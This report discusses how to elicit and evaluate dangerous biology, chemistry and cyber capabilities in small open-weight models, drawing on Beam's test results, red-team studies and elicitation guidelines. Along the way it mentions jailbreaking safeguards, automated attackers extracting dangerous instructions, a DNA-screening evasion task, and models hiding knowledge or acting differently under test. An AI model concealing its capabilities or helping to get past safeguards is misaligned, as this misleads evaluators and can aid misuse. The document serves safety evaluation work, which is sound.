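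Reflection AI gave Beam each biology question in a single turn, without tools or solved examples. The model could reason at its highest effort setting and write up to 65,536 tokens. The evaluators ran each test three times and averaged the results. They did the same with twelve other open models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a human reference score where one exists.

| Test | Questions | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Human experts |
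|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 200 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 33 |
| Advanced biology, free-form answers (WCB) | 96 | 37.9 | 47.9 | 14 |
| VCT, text-only questions | 107 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 21.1 |
| Work with human pathogens (HPCT) | 100 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 31 |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 62.4 | 78.2 | – |

The VCT questions come from a July 2026 version of the test, so the result is not strictly comparable with the scores Meta reported for its own model. On most of the biology tests, the experts answered only questions matched to their specialities.

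Reflection AI rates Beam's effect on biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially change the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam scored well above the human reference on all four biology tests, but the rating is based on a comparison with other models, several of which scored higher.

Such a comparison is less vulnerable to under-elicitation than a claim that the model lacks a capability. If single-turn questions without tools lowered every model's score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same. But models may gain different amounts from better elicitation. On a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, for example, Beam's average score was 27.9%, eleventh among the 13 models. When the evaluators counted only the best of three attempts for each DNA sequence, it scored 51.6% and came fifth. However, the test used only ten sequences,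 and a user would need some way to recognise the best attempt.

Small differences in rank mean little. Beam came first on the pathogen test, where five models scored within one point of each other. With 100 questions, the margin of error around a score of 61% is nearly 10 points either way. Running the test three times reduces the random variation in the model's answers but not the error that comes from the choice of questions.

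The chemistry result is the hardest to interpret because Reflection AI switched to letter-probability scoring for WMDP, which does not let the model reason before answering. Beam scored 62.4%, in the lower part of a range of 58.6% to 78.2%, and Reflection AI describes its capability on this test as limited. But Beam ranked first or joint third on two difficult biology tests where it could reason at length.

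Beam scored 16 points below the best model, and the margin of error is under 5 points, so chance alone can't explain the gap. Beam may know less chemistry than its rivals, or it may do poorly when it has to answer immediately with a letter, because its developer trained it intensively to reason before answering. Running the same 408 questions with reasoning switched on would help to separate these explanations and would cost little. Until then, Beam's score of 62.4% shows that it knows at least some of the material, but is only weak evidence that it doesn't know the rest.

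Refusals seem to have had little effect on Beam's score on the free-form biology test. Beam declined to answer 4.9% of the time, and excluding those responses raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. Reflection AI did not count refusals separately for the other three biology tests.

It ran all these tests without fine-tuning Beam on the subject or giving it a search engine for the knowledge questions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what a user could get by connecting Beam to a library of papers or training it further.

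### Outside tests of Beam

Gray Swan, one of two companies that also tested Beam, used an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts to extract dangerous instructions in each of 50 biology and 50 chemistry scenarios. It succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the scenarios. This test mainly measures how well Beam's refusals withstand attacks, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says her team found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap. Gray Swan's result is therefore much weaker evidence about a modified copy than about the released version.

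The security company Irregular tested Beam on private hacking exercises. Beam's success rate on separate skills ranged from 43% to 60% across categories, but it did not complete any of the long scenarios that required a whole operation. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially alter the threat. That conclusion may not hold for modified versions, which anyone can make.

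Reflection AI ran 50 of Irregular's exercises itself. It acknowledges that the software it used to run Beam as an agent was not tuned for hacking, and that better software could raise the score materially. But it doubts that this would change the overall conclusion, because Beam's success rate fell so steeply between the medium and hard exercises. This is plausible because Beam already had a command line and up to 1,000 commands per exercise, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's huge gain on buffer overflows came from getting tools for the first time. Still, a second run with better software would have tested Reflection AI's judgement.

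### What academic papers disclose

Evaluators comparing a small model's score with the wider literature will find even less detail there. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. Among papers on models that can reason at length, only 21.2% of the full texts reported whether reasoning was on or off. The figure was 2.2% for abstracts, which are all that many readers see.

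A score can be very hard to interpret if the paper doesn't say whether reasoning was turned on. For example, reasoning roughly doubled Qwen3 8B's score on FRAMES, a test whose questions require several facts. If a paper reported only one of those scores and left out the setting, readers couldn't tell whether it was the model's better or worse result.

Of the full texts, 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. After a statistical correction, 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the particular models tested. The median paper tested a model behind the best one available at the time. On a combined index of capability, the gap was about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing each year. Among papers that gave the evaluation date, the gap was about a third as large.

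Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small losses could compound. If nine separate choices in a set-up each preserved 95% of a model's performance, and their effects multiplied, the model would show 0.95⁹, or 63%, of what it could do. At 90% each, it would show 39%. They acknowledge that real choices are not independent. For instance, reasoning may make up for a poor prompt, and a solved example may fix the same formatting error as a better answer-extraction program. Multiplying the losses will therefore often exaggerate the total.

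The audit measures missing information, and a study may have used an excellent set-up without fully describing it. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the evaluations to see whether the conclusions would change. Their sample covers applied fields in general, not hazard tests, and researchers who run hazard tests may be more careful about elicitation. But anyone who cites a low score from a paper that doesn't describe its set-up can't estimate how much higher the score could have been.

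### Novices with models on computer-based tasks

The scores discussed so far come from tests in which evaluators questioned models directly. A user has to decide what to ask, judge the replies and combine them, and may do this better or worse than the evaluator's software.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by Scale Labs, SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley, compared two groups of people without expertise in biology. One group could use only internet search, while the other had access to several leading models. Some participants had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and others came from the humanities. Both groups worked on ten tasks from eight test suites, including virology troubleshooting and the design of small DNA molecules. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

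Participants with models outperformed the search-only group on nearly all tasks, and they also outperformed trained experts on several tests. The differences were largest on the longer and more complex tasks. Nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information.

The one exception was a long virology task for which the researchers supplied a key scientific paper. Scale Labs thinks the paper probably reduced the benefit of having a model. This supports the view that models help partly by finding the right information, and that they help less when people already have it.

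The best model working alone often did better than the novices who had models to help them. A test that under-elicits a model can therefore underestimate what it is capable of and still overestimate what a novice would get from it. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers could pick the best one after seeing the scores, while the novices had to choose among several without knowing which was best.

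A simple calculation shows how a person can lower a model's score. Let *m* be the share of questions the model answers correctly, *a* the chance that the user accepts a correct answer, and *b* the chance that the user replaces a wrong answer with the right one. The user's score is then

score = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that users end up with the right answer 90% of the time when the model is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, users score 74%, which is 6 points less than the model alone. If it is right 40% of the time, they score 42%, which is 2 points more, because the model gives them fewer right answers to reject and more wrong ones to correct. The finding that models do better alone may therefore not hold for small models, which make more errors. But a small model's errors may be harder to spot if it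 states them just as confidently, and users would then correct fewer than 10% of them.

### Novices in the laboratory

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier to test than doing the work. Active Site's randomised trial tested 153 novices doing the work and found no significant benefit from models overall.

The two studies are compatible. In the computer-based study, success required only a correct answer, which the model could often supply. In the laboratory, a participant also needed steady hands, sterile technique and the ability to notice when something had gone wrong. A model can describe these skills but can't exercise them for the user. Because the studies also used different models and tasks, the difference between their results does not measure how much practical skill matters.

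A finding of "no significant benefit" is also compatible with a real benefit. Suppose 5% of people complete a procedure without a model and 10% complete it with one. A trial that divided 153 people evenly between two groups would detect this doubling at most about one time in five. It would probably have detected a very large benefit, however.

Reflection AI ran a much smaller human study of Beam. Twenty people with no scientific education spent five hours writing a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with another open model, Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against a list of 14 elements. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

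Reflection AI concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The zeros give this some support, since people who scored zero with a model could not have scored lower without one. But with only ten people per group, one success among the Beam users is compatible with a true success rate as high as 39% (one-sided 95% bound). The study also had no group without a model, so it can't show whether the few people who did score would have done so without one.

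In her interview with RAND, Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path that also involves obtaining materials, building and testing an agent, and releasing it. She says researchers rely on snapshots of separate steps because the risk of the whole path is very hard to test. A model could fail to help with lab work but still save an attacker time in planning, or the reverse.

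### Applying the human studies to small models

All of the human studies used large models, so the benefit Scale Labs reports may not extend to small ones. Participants could switch between several leading systems, each with far more stored knowledge than an 8-billion-parameter model. The gains were largest on long tasks, where errors accumulate and small models seem most likely to fail.

The weak laboratory result is easier to extend to small models. If large models from mid-2025 gave novices little practical help, a small model from the same period would probably have given no more. This inference is less reliable for newer small models, because their scores on difficult science questions have risen steadily. A small model from the end of 2026 may reason better than some much larger models from 2025, even if it recalls fewer obscure facts.

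Participants in these studies used the models as provided, whereas someone who runs a small model at home can fine-tune it, connect it to a collection of papers or generate a thousand answers overnight for the cost of the electricity. Most novices would probably do none of this themselves, but they could download a version that a more skilled person had modified. None of the human studies tested novices with such a version of a small model.

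## Rules for how much elicitation is enough

No evaluator can try every prompt, tool and training method, so anyone who wants to use a low score as evidence has to decide when to stop. Several organisations have published guidance on this since 2024, but they disagree about when to stop, and several of them considered only the most capable models.

### What the guidelines require

The most specific stopping rule comes from METR (2024). An evaluator who follows it splits the tasks into a development set, for trying out improvements, and a test set for the final score. After giving the model basic training and tools, the evaluator reads its failed attempts and sorts them into three types:

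- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a bug fix or a small amount of training would cure them on nearly any task. Examples are refusals, badly formatted answers and prompts that cut off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical concept or lack a fact that the task requires.
- Tradeoffs are failures where a fix for one task could do harm on another. An agent that checks every step, for instance, may run out of tokens before it finishes.

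The evaluator must address every spurious failure, including any that first appear on the final test. For real failures, the evaluator only has to make a good-faith attempt to address them on the development set. The evaluator can stop after addressing all the major causes of failure, or after addressing the five most important and finding that new ones keep appearing. The second option limits the evaluator's work but lets them stop while the score is still rising.

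METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team later tries to beat the score. The guidelines set no minimum model size, but METR designed them mainly for tests of autonomous capabilities and calls them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR also warns that an evaluator who mistakes real failures for spurious ones may overestimate the model. On a knowledge test, a small model will often answer wrongly because it lacks the facts, and these count as real failures. Under METR's rule, its evaluator could therefore stop fairly soon after fixing refusals and formatting.

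The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute wrote for its own researchers. They have to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the tuning and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. They should also try every prompting technique that could help, including chain-of-thought. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The protocol would cover a small model if the institute tested one, but it doesn't bind any developer.

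Outside evaluators have had their own official guidance since July 2026, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network has ten members, including the UK, the United States and the European Union. Its guidance applies to automated tests of models of any size. The network recommends using two to five of a test's questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Reserving a quarter of WMDP's biology questions for the final score would leave about 318, which widens the margin of error from just under 3 percentage points to about 5.5. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. It doesn't say which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize.

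*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model cannot do something dangerous, with cyberattacks as the example. The developer picks the easiest harmful scenarios, chooses test tasks that stand in for them, and sets a score that separates an unskilled attacker from a more skilled one. The developer must then show that the model stays below that score and that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model.

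How much elicitation is enough depends on the attacker in the scenario. Limited elicitation may be enough for unsophisticated attackers, but sophisticated ones require state-of-the-art elicitation. In that case, evaluators keep revising prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Goemans and colleagues wrote the template for developers of frontier models, as a proof of concept with no legal force, but the developer of a small model could use the same argument.

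The European Union's code of practice has the most official standing. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and the Commission has confirmed that it is an adequate way to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. This includes matching the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and testing the model with the kinds of tools its users are likely to have. Signatories must also keep a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and give evaluators enough time, which the chapter suggests is at least 20 business days in most cases.

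The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which leaves out a typical small model by a wide margin. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a 4-billion-parameter model would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

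Under the rules, a provider can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general and hazardous capabilities. This exemption saves work but relies on the kind of test most likely to under-elicit. If the default prompt suits the old model better than the new one, the new model will look safer than it is.

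Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in 2026. It says developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves on release. The framework covers only models whose capabilities in risky fields approach or match the frontier, whatever their size. For releases well below that level, it considers simplified evaluation and self-governance sufficient. Most small models would get this lighter treatment, but one that specialised in biology could still fall under the full framework if it came close to the frontier in that field.

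### Matching attackers, exceeding them, or reaching a plateau

The guidelines combine different standards for how much effort is enough. One is to match the effort of a realistic attacker. This avoids spending months on methods that nobody in the scenario could use, but the standard is vague until the evaluator describes the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% on this point for tying its elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant actors. The developer lost marks partly because it didn't say what those resources were.

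A usable description of the attacker might be one person with a consumer graphics card, $5,000 for rented computing, six months and no private data. The AI Security Institute adds two things to specify: how well the attacker can apply elicitation techniques, and whether they know enough about the subject to write good prompts and judge the answers.

Open weights complicate this standard because attackers can share modified models. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Testing an open-weight model only with methods a novice could apply is therefore too weak, even if the evaluator is worried about novices.

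A stricter standard requires the test team to be more capable than the attackers it stands in for. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this "human-bounding" elicitation. The team's result is an upper bound on what attackers could achieve only if the team is at least as capable as they are. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and they can read the same published research.

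An evaluator can also add a safety margin to the score instead of doing extra elicitation. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds because some attackers may have better training data than the evaluators, and evaluators can't see every improvement that others make. A margin only allows for an assumed gap between the evaluator's score and what an attacker could achieve, whereas extra elicitation can show how large that gap is.

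Google DeepMind took a less demanding view in April 2025. It saw no clear boundary between enough elicitation and too little, and thought that requiring evaluators to outdo every attacker might be too conservative. This is reasonable for closed models, because the developer can watch for misuse and add restrictions later if a few experts get slightly more out of a model than its evaluators did. The argument is weaker for open weights because the developer can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

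Under the plateau standard, the evaluator continues until more effort stops raising the score, as Goemans and colleagues recommend for sophisticated attackers. This standard doesn't require a description of the attacker. However, a score can level off because the evaluator keeps trying the same kind of method. On the buffer-overflow exercises, for example, GPT-4 Turbo with tools and written reasoning scored about twice what Glazunov and Brand expected from more samples alone. A plateau is convincing only if the evaluator has tried several kinds of method, including fine-tuning and any tools that users could easily add.

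For a small open-weight model, the plateau standard with a margin seems the most workable, because it is practical to continue elicitation until the gains stop and hard to know who will attack with the model once it is released. A description of likely attackers still helps evaluators choose which tools to test and decide whether to score the model by majority vote or by pass@k.

### Methods that do not exist yet

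Redwood Research's bound holds for a fixed model in a fixed environment. Redwood points out that better training methods and tools could make an open-weight model much more dangerous over time, and that no developer can assemble a test team that outdoes "the entirety of the ML research community". Any developer can repeat the tests as methods improve, but only one that hasn't released the weights can restrict the model if its score rises too far. Goemans and colleagues likewise say that a safety case for an open release needs more foresight.

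Taken strictly, this objection would rule out every open release, even of a model with 100 million parameters. The usual reply is that developers should decide whether to release a model by comparing it with what people can already download. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework calls the difference marginal risk, and rates it as minimal if a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Future methods also matter less in this comparison, because a new technique that raised the scores of old and new models by the same amount would not change the difference between them.

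The reply is strong for most small models because larger open-weight models already contain more knowledge. On WMDP's biology questions, for example, gpt-oss-120b scored more than 20 points higher than either version of Gemma 3 4B. A new small model could add convenience, since it runs privately on an ordinary laptop and can generate thousands of answers at almost no cost. The fairest comparison is therefore with other models that run on the same hardware.

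Relying on comparisons has two problems. The evaluator has to elicit both models equally well, or the difference in their scores will partly reflect the difference in effort. Small increases can also add up over many releases, as the framework acknowledges. Comparing each new model with a fixed set of older models, as well as with the latest ones, would reveal the cumulative increase.

### Positive controls in practice

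A score can also level off because the procedure is bad at finding the capability. METR recommends checking the procedure on a familiar reference model and suggests a password-locked model as a further test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into a number that evaluators can report. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the procedure finds the capability in a model that has it, and *q*₀ the chance that it reports the capability in a model that lacks it. After the procedure finds nothing in *n* independent trials, the odds that the model is capable change by a factor of

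[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

Here 1 − *q*₁ is the miss rate. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, a single negative result cuts the odds that the model has the capability to a ninth of their previous value. If *q*₀ is 0.85, it cuts them only to two thirds, because the procedure reports the capability in nearly every model, and a negative result could easily be chance. An evaluator therefore also needs negative controls, which are models known to lack the capability. Kaur wrote the formula for attempts to provoke harmful outputs, but the reasoning applies equally to capability tests. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but that almost none report how often their procedure succeeds on these models.

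Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial when an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last reply, because the prompts aren't independent. By the same logic, an evaluator who tunes a prompt on one locked model and then asks that model 800 questions has tested the procedure once. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, an evaluator needs 29 different controls in a row without a miss, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%.

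The controls should go through the whole procedure rather than each technique separately. *The Elicitation Game* found signs that combining techniques improves elicitation, so testing them one at a time could overstate the procedure's miss rate. Even with the whole procedure, controls will understate the miss rate if the real model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if it hides its knowledge better than the controls do.

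### A worked plan for a 4-billion-parameter model

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to release the weights of a chat model with 4 billion parameters, and needs to know whether it could guide a novice through specialised laboratory troubleshooting. The test has 1,600 questions that call for short written answers, so blind guesses almost never succeed. The evaluators use 800 questions for tuning and keep the other 800 for the final score. Before they start, they write down the following plan:

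- The decision threshold is 40%, the average score of trained technicians.
- They try eight wordings of the prompt, then add three or ten solved examples from two different sets.
- They run the best version with and without reasoning, and set the token limit high enough for at least 98% of replies to finish.
- They draw 32 answers to each question and take a majority vote, because a novice can't tell which answer is right. They report pass@32 separately for users who could. This follows *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, which recommends pass@n only where it fits the threat, and otherwise allows weaker methods such as voting.
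- They fine-tune the model on solved problems from the same subject, none of them taken from the test. A comparison model that never saw the subject gets the same training.
- For the open-book test, they give the model a search engine and compare it with novices who use the same one.
- As positive controls, they use 30 copies of the model that know a specialist subject but have learned to hide it.
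- They stop when three consecutive stages, using different kinds of method, have together raised the tuning score by less than 2 points.

The evaluators teach 30 copies of the model a harmless subject, the microbiology of cheese, because copies with hidden hazardous knowledge would themselves be dangerous. They then use several kinds of training to make the copies hide what they learned. The elicitation procedure brings all 30 to within 4 points of their known scores, which puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 9.5%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the procedure may not work as well on the hazardous subject.

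The controls also help set the margin for under-elicitation. The evaluators allow 4 points for the largest shortfall they saw in a control and another 4 for methods that someone may publish after release. The second figure is a judgement that no experiment can settle. The model passes if its final score, plus about 3 points for sampling error and 8 for under-elicitation, is below 40%.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two possible models. Each row up to the last gives the best score so far on the tuning questions.

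| Stage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, immediate answer | 14 | 13 |
| Best of eight prompts | 17 | 15 |
| Solved examples added | 18 | 17 |
| Reasoning switched on | 24 | 22 |
| Majority vote over 32 answers | 25 | 24 |
| Fine-tuning | 25 | 30 |
| Fine-tuned model with a new prompt and tools | 25 | 34 |
| Final score on the other 800 questions | 24 | 33 |

Model A's result supports the claim that the capability is absent. The last three stages added only 1 point, so the evaluators could stop. With both allowances, its score is 24 + 3 + 8 = 35%, below the threshold. It would have stayed below the threshold with any under-elicitation allowance under 13 points, and reporting that limit lets readers who distrust the 8-point allowance apply their own.

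Model B's result doesn't support the conclusion that the capability is absent, although its final score is also below 40%. The last three stages added 12 points, and the evaluators ran out of time before the gains stopped. With the allowances, its total is 44%. Fine-tuning raised Model B's score by 6 points but the comparison model's by only 1, so Model B probably knew much of the material already. The developer can continue the elicitation or treat the model as capable. An evaluator who stopped at any stage before fine-tuning would have judged Model B to be the safer of the two models.

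The open-book test separately checks whether the model would help people who can already search. With the search engine, Model A scores 39% and the novices score 41%, so the model probably wouldn't add much. If it had scored 60%, the evidence that it lacks the knowledge would be just as strong, but the developer could no longer use this test to argue that the model offers little help.

Whether Model A's result is good enough for a release depends on the stakes. With a prior of 20% and a miss rate of 10%, the earlier calculation gave a 2.6% probability that the model is capable. Under Kaur's decision rule, the developer should release the model only if the odds that it is dangerous are no higher than 1 to *L*, where *L* is how many times worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. If *L* is 30, the highest acceptable probability is about 3.2% and Model A passes. If *L*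 is 100, the limit is about 1% and it fails. To meet the 1% limit, the evaluators would have to show a miss rate below about 3.8%, which takes 78 controls without a miss.

### Why the plan costs less for a small model

The compute required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. In the example, most of the tokens come from voting. If each answer averages 4,000 tokens, drawing 32 answers to each of 800 questions takes about 100 million tokens. The plan includes four such runs, and the other stages bring the total to perhaps 450 million, plus 30 million tokens of fine-tuning.

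For a 4-billion-parameter model, that comes to about 4.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Repeating the procedure on the 30 controls brings the total to 1.3 × 10²⁰. If a data-centre graphics card sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, the whole plan would take about 190 hours and cost under $400, not counting the training that creates the controls. For a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token, it would take about 19,000 hours and cost around $37,000.

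The small model also needs less memory. At two bytes per parameter, it occupies 8 gigabytes and fits on one card, while the larger one occupies 800 gigabytes and needs many cards, with still more for fine-tuning. But the small model saves less computation when the large model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Reflection AI's Beam uses 23.4 billion per token, so generating a token takes about six times as much computation as it does for the 4-billion-parameter model, rather than the 125 times it would take if Beam used all its parameters.

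Other costs don't fall with model size. Experts have to write and check the questions, and WMDP's questions cost more than $200,000. Evaluators have to read the failed attempts, and the open-book test needs novices. For a small model, these costs far exceed the cost of computing. Once a good test exists, extra prompts, samples and controls add very little to the total cost, so cost is a poor reason for testing a small model only with its default prompt.
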